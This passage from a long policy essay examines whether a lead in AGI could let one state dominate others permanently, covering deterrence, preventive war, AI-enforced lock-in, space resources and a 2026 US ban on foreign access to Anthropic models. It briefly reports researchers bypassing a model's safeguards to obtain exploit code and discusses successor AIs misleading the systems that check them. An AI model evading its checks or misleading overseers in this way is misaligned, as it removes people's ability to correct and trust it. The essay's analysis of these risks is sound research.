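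Timing is another weakness. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. Karl Mueller, who also writes in the collection, expects outsiders to have difficulty judging how close a country is to AGI. They may act too late to stop the project, or start a conflict over one that would have failed anyway. Secrecy is also a problem. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks, but an attack that looks like an ordinary fault does not deter anyone. It only delays the project, because the staff and most of the chips would still be there afterwards.

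MAIM is therefore a better reason to expect sabotage than stability. It might still protect countries that could not carry out sabotage themselves, if the United States and China each kept the other from becoming dominant.

### How likely is preventive war?

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of opinion on how likely AI is to cause one. They place a 2025 article by Burdette, Mueller and colleagues at the low end. According to its title, AI could cause the next big war in six ways but "probably won't". Mueller argues that leaders with a motive for preventive war would start one only if they also concluded that an attack would leave them better off. They might instead accept the risk of falling behind or try to catch up.

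Patell and Guest model the rival's choice. The rival stays at peace only if

p ≤ c / V

where p is the probability that a leader which now seems restrained will turn aggressive once it has a decisive advantage, c the cost of a preventive war to the rival, and V what the rival would lose if the leader did turn aggressive. If that loss would be ten times as bad as the war, the rival attacks once p exceeds 10%. If the leader has nuclear weapons, the war could be nearly as bad as the loss, and the rival would have to be almost certain of aggression before an attack made sense.

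In reality, the rival would also be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible and whether the leader was about to get one. If it put each of the three probabilities at one half, it would put its overall chance of becoming a victim at 12.5%. Patell and Guest think the leader could reduce this fear further by credibly promising restraint. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not attack. That supports the lower estimates only weakly, because a nuclear-armed China still could not have disarmed the United States.

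The leading country might also start the war. Goldstein and Salib suggested in Lawfare in March 2025 that the first country with AGI might be tempted to attack before others caught up. In all these cases, governments would act on what they believed about AI, so Aschenbrenner's argument could contribute to a war even if it were wrong.

A frightened country might also make its own nuclear weapons easier to launch. Horowitz (2026) expects countries to be more likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways if they are less confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Few agreements limit this danger. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026, and according to the Arms Control Association's *AI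 and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since.

### The 184 countries without nuclear weapons

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) notes that only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Slightly more than half of humanity lives in the other 184 members of the United Nations, and dominating those countries would take far less than a disarming nuclear strike. Hendrycks and his co-authors use the term "subnuclear dominance" for the power to subdue adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's essential infrastructure.

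The Gulf War is a much better comparison for a war against a country without nuclear weapons. A defence that stopped 99% of incoming missiles would let two out of 200 through, which would be inadequate against nuclear warheads, but two conventional warheads would do comparatively little damage. Fearon expects that the first countries to use AI well on the battlefield will gain an advantage over non-nuclear opponents, as Azerbaijan did with drones in Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AI would favour defenders once several countries had it, but this would not help a country without comparable AI.

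Military victory would not necessarily bring political control. Winter-Levy points out that the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology than its opponents. In both wars, it depended on human soldiers and on public willingness to keep sending them. Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator using robot police and constant surveillance to control his own people, and an occupying power could use the same tools.

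Most of the 184 countries without nuclear weapons have no nuclear ally. Some, such as Japan, South Korea and Germany, rely on an American promise to defend them. That promise would not protect them from the United States itself. Against China, it would depend on whether an American president would risk a nuclear strike on Los Angeles to save Tokyo. In Fearon's auction, a country will usually bid more for its own survival than for an ally's.

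## What could make such dominance permanent?

No empire has been permanent. Empires declined because rivals copied their technology or formed coalitions against them, they cost more than they yielded, their rulers died and the successors quarrelled, or soldiers or subjects stopped obeying. Advanced AI could plausibly weaken each of these causes. To remove them for good, a state would need AI that kept doing what its owners intended for centuries. Nobody knows how to build that, though staying dominant for fifty years would require much less.

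### Rivals and coalitions

A dominant state can lose its lead through its own inventions. In 1906 Britain's Royal Navy launched HMS Dreadnought, the first battleship armed only with big guns. It made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own large fleet, so Germany could compete from an almost even start. The historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google head Eric Schmidt use this example in a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay on the United States and China as AI empires. They add that Britain doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, while its government was taking on the cost of old-age pensions.

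AI might eventually bring the world to "technological maturity", which the philosopher William MacAskill describes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) as a hypothetical point at which no major technology is left to discover. No rival could then overturn the leader's dominance with a new invention. But followers would still catch up unless the leader also had something they could not copy.

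Coalitions have defeated powers that no single rival could beat, including Napoleon's France in 1814 and 1815. Together, the members must be stronger than the leading country, and they need time to organise. A country that had grown stronger than the rest of the world combined would be safe from any coalition. A somewhat weaker leader might use AI to detect an alliance early and offer one of its members a better deal. It might also stop other countries from building advanced AI, which would leave them little strength to combine.

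In another scenario MacAskill considers, conquest stops because defending territory becomes much easier than attacking it and stays that way up to technological maturity. Even weak states could then hold their territory indefinitely. This would help a dominant state keep its own territory, but it would also make other states harder to coerce. It could make a world with several powers permanent as easily as a world with one.

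### Rulers, soldiers and subjects

An empire can break up when its ruler dies, as Alexander the Great's did after 323 BC, when his generals fought over it. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI that closely imitated him. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and the regime could have lasted until somebody outside it intervened. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a similar effect, and would also give rulers a selfish reason to entrench themselves, because they would live to enjoy the results.

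Most modern states survive the death of their leaders, but they still change slowly as younger people with different values replace older ones. MacAskill thinks this slow change could stop too. He expects the great majority of future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, and he thinks parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences. A government whose citizens had been designed to support it would not have to watch them. Designing citizens would not win over the billions of people already living in other countries, so a dominant state would still have to control or satisfy them.

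Until now, controlling people has required other people, who can refuse. In August 1991, special forces in Moscow refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. The essay *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* describes the usual dilemma of autocrats. Capable subordinates are the most dangerous, so autocrats often prefer loyal but mediocre ones and end up with a badly run state. AI could help them escape this dilemma by monitoring their officials or doing the officials' work.

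Governments have begun to try using AI both to monitor officials and to replace them. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments found it intolerable and began to withdraw it in 2019. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of the federal government's operations within two years.

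These are announcements and an abandoned experiment, so they are weak evidence that AI can replace the people who work for a state. The fate of Zero Trust suggests that officials will resist while they still have the power to. The essay's main objection is that AI systems need a small staff of engineers and data scientists, at least for the foreseeable future. A ruler who replaced a million officials with AI would depend on a few hundred people instead. This smaller group would be easier to watch and reward, but each member could do far more damage.

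### The cost of empire

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt think the two AI empires, the United States and China, are in more danger from exhaustion than from conquest. They argue that empires usually fail because defending their possessions uses up their money, the consent of their subjects or the loyalty of their elites. Britain won two world wars and then had to sell imperial assets to pay for them. The rivalry may therefore depend less on who builds powerful AI first than on who can afford the race. They also think AI will greatly speed up the imperial cycle of expansion, overstretch and break-up, which used to take a century or more.

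Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) reports that large American technology companies have committed more than $600 billion to capital spending in 2026, much of it borrowed. China reportedly plans to spend $295 billion over five years on a national network of data centres, mostly by issuing long-term government bonds. It puts the US government's 2024 interest payments at about $881 billion, compared with $874 billion for defence. On the present path, interest would cost twice as much as defence by 2036. America can borrow from foreigners because they want dollars, while China has to raise the money at home through state-directed banks.

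These figures are a good reason to doubt that either country can keep up the race for decades if AI earns too little to repay the investment. They matter less for a country that has already won. Britain ran up its debts fighting states of roughly its own strength, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have no such opponents. If its economy also grew as fast as believers in an intelligence explosion expect, its old debts would soon be small relative to its output. For example, if a government owed a year's output, output doubled every two years and the government borrowed nothing more, the debt would equal about 3% of annual output after a decade. New loans would probably carry higher interest, but the rate on existing fixed-rate debts would not rise.

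Manpower is the other great cost of empire. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt observe that the most durable empires relied on informal cooperation with local elites, while those that ruled by brutality did not last long. Robots might make coercion cheaper than it has ever been. A dominant state might not need to govern foreign countries either. If it only wanted to stop them from building rival AI, it would need only inspections, surveillance and an occasional attack, which are far cheaper than a colonial administration.

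The objection is therefore strongest if AI progress is slow. A dominant country whose economy grew at 3% a year would face the same limits Britain did, including voters who would rather spend the money on themselves. Infobae cites opposition to new data centres in Texas and Utah as an early example of such resistance.

### Goals that do not drift

Cheap robots and long-lived rulers might keep a state in power for a long time, but the state's aims could still change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a set of aims almost indefinitely. They count a feature of the world as locked in once its long-run outcome has become much less uncertain.

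MacAskill summarises how a dominant state could make its dominance permanent. It would first write down what it wanted to preserve, possibly in a long and complicated constitution. It would then train an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. Next it would give the AGI the means to do so, for example by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and accept the AGI's ruling in disputed cases. These systems would also look for anyone trying to build robots that would not obey it.

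The state would then have to protect the AGI from damage and gradual change. A trained AI model is a long list of numbers, which a computer can copy exactly, so the state could keep copies in many places. Suppose it kept ten copies and replaced any losses at the end of each year. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be one in 100 billion billion. The working versions might change as they learned. The state could check them by restarting the original and asking it whether they still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court's interpretation.

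The argument depends on several assumptions, the most important being that the first AGI has the goal its makers intended. If they made a mistake, the copies would preserve it. The calculation with ten copies covers fires and bombs but not a flaw that all the copies share, such as a particular wording that persuades the AGI to ignore part of the constitution. Anyone who found such a flaw could use it against every robot in the country.

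Checking may also become harder over time. The original AGI would have to judge successors that might be much more capable than itself and might know how to mislead it. The state could forbid such successors, but then it would have to be sure nobody else was building them. The state would also have to decide how the original AGI should apply an old text to situations its writers never imagined.

The argument also assumes that no outside force could destroy the system. MacAskill's example begins with a state or alliance that has no military equal, so it explains how AGI-based enforcement could preserve dominance but not how a country or alliance would gain it. He thinks countries without this advantage could still use AGI-based enforcement at home, or use it to enforce a treaty with one another if they could inspect each other's military AI.

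Supporters of the claim that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years have acknowledged its weaknesses. The blog post *Weak point in "most important century"* calls its author's own main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". That discussion had only some informal notes by Riedel behind it, not a detailed technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the argument in full, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years. The steps about copying and storage rely on ordinary computer science, but the argument also requires reliable goals, which remain an unsolved research problem.

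### From ten years to forever

A state's dominance could become irreversible long before anyone had the technology for permanent control. MacAskill suggests that rulers who are very likely to stay in power for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty, and so may never lose power. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. The table compares three regimes that each have a 10% chance of losing power in their first ten years.

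| Chance of losing power | Still in power after 70 years | After 1,270 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every decade | 48% | under 0.001% | 0% |
| 10% in every period, with each period twice as long as the last | 73% | 48% | 0% |
| 10% in the first period and half as much in each later one, with periods again doubling | 83% | 81% | 81% |

Only the third regime, which has to keep finding more reliable and longer-lasting methods, has any chance of being permanent. MacAskill argues that AI might provide these methods because it could forecast dangers better, prevent rebellions and manage natural disasters, and because disruptive inventions would eventually stop appearing. But he does not show that the risk to the regime would fall fast enough, and even a small risk that never went away would eventually end it.

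He uses the broader term "persistent path-dependence" for outcomes that could easily have gone differently, last for a large part of civilisation's future and predictably affect how good that future is. He thinks events within the lifetimes of people now alive are reasonably likely to have such effects. He expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others after an intelligence explosion, and then to protect its position. Part of his evidence is that rulers throughout history have tried to entrench themselves, from medieval crusades against heretics to Stalin's purges. This is good evidence that future rulers would try, but history contains very little evidence of lasting success, so his conclusion depends on new technology making entrenchment last.

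MacAskill replies that past upheaval does not prove there will be more. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. The comparison illustrates how upheaval could end, but it doesn't help predict when that would happen or whether one country would then be dominant.

### The resources of the solar system

Davidson thinks resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured most of the rest could in principle increase its output enormously, as long as it did not run out of raw materials.

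Suppose the leading country and the rest of the world have equal resources, but the leader's technology makes its resources nine times as productive. The leader then has 90% of world output. Once the others copy its technology, its share falls to 50%. But if the leader has meanwhile taken 90% of the usable resources in the solar system, it will still have about 90% of output after the others catch up.

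In this example, the country is already far ahead when it goes into space. Davidson is less sure that space could put a country ahead in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might get 60% of the new resources, which would leave its share unchanged. It could get much more only if the race were winner-takes-all, for instance because the first to arrive could keep everyone else out. He finds this plausible but leaves the question open. Other countries would have good reason to resist if they saw what was coming, though the leader might try to reassure them by credibly committing to respect their sovereignty.

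MacAskill extends the argument to other stars. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. The craft would carry AI and tiny robots that could build an industry on arrival. If star systems were easy to defend, their first owners could hold them indefinitely, whether they acquired them by arriving first, by winning an auction or under some agreed scheme.

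No country can do any of this today. Doing it would require factories in space that could build more factories, and nobody knows whether defence there would be easier than attack. The leader would also remain vulnerable on Earth while it built those factories. A nuclear-armed rival that could not reach the asteroids could still threaten New York or Shanghai, and it might do so before the balance of power had shifted too far.

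The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds both the United States and China, allows every state to explore and use space freely but forbids any state to make part of it national territory by claiming, using or occupying it. The treaty also prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit. It is less clear on whether a company or state may keep what it mines, and since 2015 American law has allowed American citizens to own material they extract from asteroids. A country could perhaps use most of the sun's energy without formally claiming any territory.

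The treaty has no enforcement body, and a party can leave a year after giving notice, so it could do little to restrain a state that was already dominant. It might still be useful earlier, because a withdrawal would warn other countries while they could respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends working out a legal framework for property in space before AI progress accelerates, on the grounds that some agreements will be feasible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

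### A state that stays strong but changes its mind

In 1989 the Soviet Union still had hundreds of thousands of soldiers in Eastern Europe, but its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, chose not to use them when the communist governments there fell. The Soviet economy was in trouble, but the army could have crushed the protests, as it had in Hungary in 1956. Soviet control ended largely because the people in charge were no longer willing to do what was needed to keep it.

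A state with a decisive advantage could change in the same way. Its government might decide to share its technology, or to let other countries build defences it could not overcome. Dominance would last only if every later government chose to keep it, since any one of them could give it up for good. Change could also make things worse for people in other countries. An aggressive government could replace a restrained one and inherit its weapons, and people abroad would have had no say.

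This is a serious objection to the claim that a state's policies would be permanent, but a weaker one to the claim that its dominance would be, because rulers seldom give up an advantage that protects them. MacAskill accepts that a hegemon's government might change dramatically over time, but he thinks it would still matter for the long run whether the United States or China became the hegemon. He also suggests that the American founders may already have shaped the distant future, if the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds the founders' liberal values into AI-enforced institutions.

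To make its dominance permanent, a state would have to prevent its own future governments from giving it up. An autocrat might welcome this, but a democracy would have to put AI systems in charge of stopping later voters from ending its dominance, even if most of them wanted to.

### Fifty years

Nearly all the difficulties with permanent dominance concern very long periods. To have a 90% chance of staying dominant for a thousand years, a state would have to keep its annual risk of losing that position to about one in 10,000. To have the same chance over fifty years, it would need to keep the risk to about one in 500. The first regime in the table has a 10% chance of losing power each decade, which gives it almost no chance of lasting a millennium but a 59% chance of lasting fifty years.

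A country with a large initial lead in AI might stay dominant for fifty years if it controlled the supply of chips and were willing to sabotage competitors. It would not need immortal rulers, factories in space or an AI that kept the same goals for centuries. Soviet control over Eastern Europe lasted about 44 years, so a Pole who was forty when it began would have had to live to 84 to see it end.

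## What protects people in other countries today, and how much of it would remain?

People can't vote in foreign countries, but powerful states still limit what they do to foreigners. Foreigners can refuse to supply things the state wants, such as chips, minerals and military bases. They can also resist or turn to a rival, and some of the state's own citizens and soldiers may object to cruelty. Advanced AI could weaken all of these restraints, though probably at different speeds. In June 2026 the United States barred all foreigners from two leading American AI models for 18 days, an early example of how quickly access to AI can disappear.

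### What foreigners can refuse to supply

A state that needs foreigners has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not necessarily to treat them well. Plantation owners needed the people they enslaved, yet treated them brutally. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what the other side wants.

American AI companies now need foreign researchers, who have influence because they can work elsewhere if they dislike how they are treated. The researchers would lose that influence once AI did the research. Foreign factory workers would probably keep theirs longer, because replacing them takes robots as well as software.

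A large market gives a country influence because sellers do not want to lose its customers. In *Cut Off*, an essay published shortly before the June ban, Leicht argues that this influence is weaker for frontier AI than for ordinary software. Another copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing, so every extra customer is welcome. But serving another customer with a frontier model uses scarce chips, so a company that serves a German bank may have to turn away an American one. This argument depends on chips being scarce, and Leicht himself recommends building many more data centres to end the shortage.

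Trade could still benefit both sides even if the dominant country became better at making everything. Suppose its robots can produce 100 doses of medicine or 100 kilos of food in an hour, while a foreign worker can produce one dose or four kilos. If they trade two kilos of food for one dose, the worker gets two doses for an hour's work instead of one. The dominant country gets four kilos of food for two doses, and growing that food itself would have taken as much robot time as making four doses. But if the trade ended, the worker would get half as much medicine, while the dominant country would need only about one more minute of robot time. The worker would therefore have lost most of his bargaining power. He might also lose his land if robots could use it more productively and their owners outbid him for it.

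Scarce inputs are a stronger form of leverage. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. It suspended them within weeks as part of a truce in which the United States cut tariffs. America's allies have similar leverage in the chip industry. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, no credible system of export controls on frontier AI would work without countries such as Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

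AI could erode this leverage by finding substitutes for rare materials or rediscovering how to make advanced machines. Until then, rapid growth would increase demand for those materials and machines. A stronger state could also take minerals more easily than know-how. An army can seize a mine, but a factory full of chipmaking machines is of little use without the engineers who understand it.

Military bases give their hosts some influence too. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory, and the United States had to change its plans. Long-range drones and better satellites would make such permission less valuable. A leading state would still want sensors and missile defences close to a rival, and allies to help enforce export controls. But it would need these much less once it had no serious rival.

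### Resisting, leaving or turning to a rival

Countries can still play rival powers against each other, as Egypt did when the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for the Aswan High Dam in 1956 and the Soviet Union eventually financed it instead. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Nobody can switch off a model that Singapore has already downloaded. But if either the United States or China became dominant, countries would have no second power to ask for a better model, and the ones they had downloaded would fall further behind each year.

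Emigration would offer less protection under a dominant state, because that state could also reach people in other countries. The safest place to go might be the dominant state itself. The United States naturalises hundreds of thousands of immigrants each year, while China naturalises very few. A state that no longer needed foreign workers would have less reason to let them in.

Resistance usually works by making control too much of a burden for the occupier. When France and Belgium occupied Germany's Ruhr region in 1923 to collect coal, German miners and railwaymen refused to cooperate, so the occupiers had to bring in thousands of their own railway workers. An occupier with robots to dig and transport the coal would have had less trouble. People in an occupied country might still use AI for sabotage or hacking, which could make the occupation unpleasant for the occupier even if it could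 not force them to leave.

### Objections from inside the dominant state

In 1968 an American helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between American soldiers and Vietnamese villagers during the My Lai massacre and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked the villagers. A robot army would do something like this only if its makers had designed it to. It would also spare the dominant country's own soldiers, whose deaths are one of the main reasons voters oppose wars.

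AI companies could become a new group that refuses government demands, as Anthropic did in its clash with the Pentagon. But according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the surveillance it refused to support was domestic, so that limit protected Americans. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the company's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use its Mythos model in cyber operations against foreign adversaries.

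The US government has tried to limit such refusals. In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, it told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the memorandum also requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on. A government has good reason to prevent a supplier from switching off a weapon during a battle, but the rule also means that fewer people could stop the government from misusing the weapon.

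Public sympathy may last longer than the other restraints, because it does not depend on foreigners being useful. PEPFAR, the American HIV programme begun in 2003, has saved an estimated 25 million lives, mostly in Africa. But in 2025 a new administration cut foreign aid sharply and closed the agency that delivered much of it, so the protection sympathy offers also depends on who is in power. Chinese citizens who disapproved of their government's treatment of foreigners would have fewer ways than Americans to do anything about it.

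### The intelligence curse across borders

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare the effects of AI to those of oil and other natural resources. States that live on such resources often do less for ordinary citizens than states with more varied economies. Most governments get their income from people who work, pay taxes and buy things, so spending on schools and health partly pays for itself. Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces workers to remove this incentive to invest in people. Governments and companies would earn their income from AI and neglect the people they no longer needed.

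The argument is stronger for people in other countries. Citizens who had lost their economic value might still have votes and courts, or at least be able to hold mass protests in the capital, but people abroad would have none of these. Rich democracies spend about a fifth of their output on public social programmes, mainly for their own residents, but in 2024 they gave only about a third of 1% of their national income in official aid. The comparison is imperfect because residents pay for most of these programmes themselves, but it suggests that governments do little for people who neither vote for them nor pay them taxes.

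Outsiders' own governments could also become less able to protect them. If an American AI system replaced Kenya's accountants, their fees would go to an American company, and Kenya would lose the taxes the accountants had paid. Its government might make up for the loss by selling minerals or renting land for foreign data centres. It would then depend more on the dominant state and less on Kenyans, whom both governments might neglect.

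But the resource curse has exceptions. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it saved much of the money for its citizens. It also gives about 1% of its national income in aid, one of the highest shares in the world. A state that did not need outsiders would also have less reason to exploit them. Much of the cruelty of colonial rule came from the demand for labour, and a country with robots would not need forced labour.

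### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic presented its Mythos model in April 2026. The model was so good at finding software flaws that the company initially gave it only to selected organisations, to let them repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) counts 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 unnamed organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, also received access. In early June, Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026).

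On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to trusted partners and Fable 5, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later the US government sent the company an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it had to suspend access for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. The New Statesman (2026) reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond.

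Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

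Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified it on national security grounds in a letter to the company. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that the administration feared intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, and that someone might use them for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

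Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details and that the flaws it had been shown were minor and already known. It later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process. It also warned that the standard applied to Fable 5 would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but the German Marshall Fund reports that more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts also signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

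Allied governments lost a tool that many were already using to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had only just gained access, and accounts differ on whether it had begun using the model. Some of the earliest testers kept an older preview version, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

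Britain asked for an exemption from the US ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that a source had told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment. A senior Pentagon official defended the ban with the words "America First. Always." Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, took the ban as evidence that the country needed more AI capability of its own. The European Commission said such measures must not discriminate against partners, and the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau wrote that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reported calls in South Korea to use the country's position in the chip industry as leverage.

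The government restored access for Americans first. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the government more access to important new models before their release.

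In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The government later dropped these limits too.

### How much the cut-off proves

The ban showed that the United States could take its best AI away from its closest allies in an evening, and that they could do little about it right away. Their main leverage works slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chipmaking machines, for example, American companies might not feel much effect for months.

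The ban is weaker evidence that the United States wants to hold allies down. It lasted less than three weeks, and its stated purpose was security, though the evidence behind that was doubtful. Americans lost access too, and City AM mentions reports that the government had wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether while it assessed them, rather than to target Britain or Europe. Foreign users could also switch to Anthropic's older models or to Chinese ones, which reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. Losing access would be much more serious if hospitals and power grids depended on a model with no close substitute.

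Anthropic could not tell foreigners apart from Americans, so the ban also affected American customers and gave them their own reasons to want it lifted. This may have helped foreigners. A future ban could affect foreigners alone if companies checked their users' citizenship. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which of their users were foreign nationals, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, predicted that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models.

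Foreign access stayed narrower after the ban. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, about eleven weeks after the first American organisations got it back, partly because of negotiations over the terms. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the company also declined to give it to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, although similar American organisations had access. The reports describe this as the company's own decision, so outsiders can lose access without any government order.

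### How outsiders might live under a dominant state

In the best case, people in other countries would be rich and free, and might live better than anyone does today, but they would be powerless to make this last. If the dominant country had 95% of world output, it could raise everyone else's income by 19% by giving away 1% of its own. It would be most likely to do so if its voters cared about foreigners, its institutions stayed liberal and it did not feel threatened.

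People in other countries might depend on access to AI that the dominant state could withdraw at any time. Winter-Levy and his colleagues expect tighter restrictions if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheap alternatives, because security agencies would then have stronger reasons to limit who uses them. Leicht thinks an American government would eventually use access as a bargaining tool in unrelated disputes, as the United States already does with tariffs and intelligence sharing. China used access to its market in a similar way in 2021, when it blocked most imports from Lithuania after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office there under its own name.

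A state that still needed something scarce and had the force to demand it might make outsiders pay tribute. In February 2025 Trump demanded $500 billion worth of Ukrainian minerals in return for past American aid. Ukraine negotiated, and the agreement it signed in April did not treat that aid as a debt. A country facing a truly dominant state would have less room to negotiate. The tribute could also be obedience, such as votes at the United Nations or a promise not to train large AI models.

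Direct rule would bring the dominant state little profit if its robots could already make most of what it wanted. Fear or ideology would be a more likely motive for ruling other countries. For example, the state might decide that inspections were not enough to stop foreigners from building dangerous AI or biological weapons, or it might want to impose its own form of government. Cheap automated policing would make direct rule more tempting.

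Outsiders could also die in very large numbers. A dominant state might kill them because it saw them as a permanent threat or held a genocidal ideology. It might also take the land and energy they needed and let them starve, even if it had no particular wish to kill them. The greatest danger may come before any state is dominant, while others can still fight back. A nuclear war to prevent one country from becoming dominant could ruin harvests around the world, including in neutral countries.

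## How have overwhelmingly strong states treated outsiders in the past?

No country has ever been as far ahead of the rest as a dominant AI power would be. The nearest precedents are the European empires after industrialisation and the United States, first during the four years when it alone had atomic bombs and again after the Soviet Union collapsed. The European empires conquered most of Africa and much of Asia. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during those four years, and after 1991 it went to war only with countries that had no nuclear weapons. Cost and fear of retaliation seem to have restrained these states more than morality did, though morality had some effect when people at home pressed for it.

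### How Europe got ahead

The historian Daniel Headrick estimates that Europeans or their descendants controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914, counting former colonies such as the United States. He attributes much of the increase to a few inventions. Steam gunboats could travel up rivers against the current, quinine let European soldiers survive malaria, and breech-loading rifles and machine guns let small forces defeat large ones. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an army of about 25,000 under British command killed some 11,000 of its opponents in a morning and lost 48 men.

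Communications improved just as much. In the 1830s a letter from London took five to eight months to reach India. By the 1870s a telegram took a few hours, so Britain could direct a distant war while it was happening.

The economist Angus Maddison estimated that the combined share of world output produced by Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand rose from about 25% in 1820 to 54% in 1913. China's share fell from 33% to 9%, and India's from 16% to under 8%. These estimates are rough, but the pattern resembles Davidson's model, in which one country outgrows the others but they need not become poorer. Maddison estimated that output per person in India rose by about a quarter. Even so, Indian textile workers lost their livelihoods to British factories, and millions of people starved.

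The gap in weapons was not always decisive. Ethiopia bought modern rifles from several European countries and destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. It could get the rifles because the Europeans were competing with one another and some were willing to sell.

### Famine in British India

The East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army, took over tax collection in Bengal in 1765. The British government replaced it as India's ruler in 1858, after a large rebellion. By 1900 about a thousand senior civil servants, nearly all British, headed an administration for almost 300 million people. Roughly two thirds of the soldiers who kept them in power were Indian.

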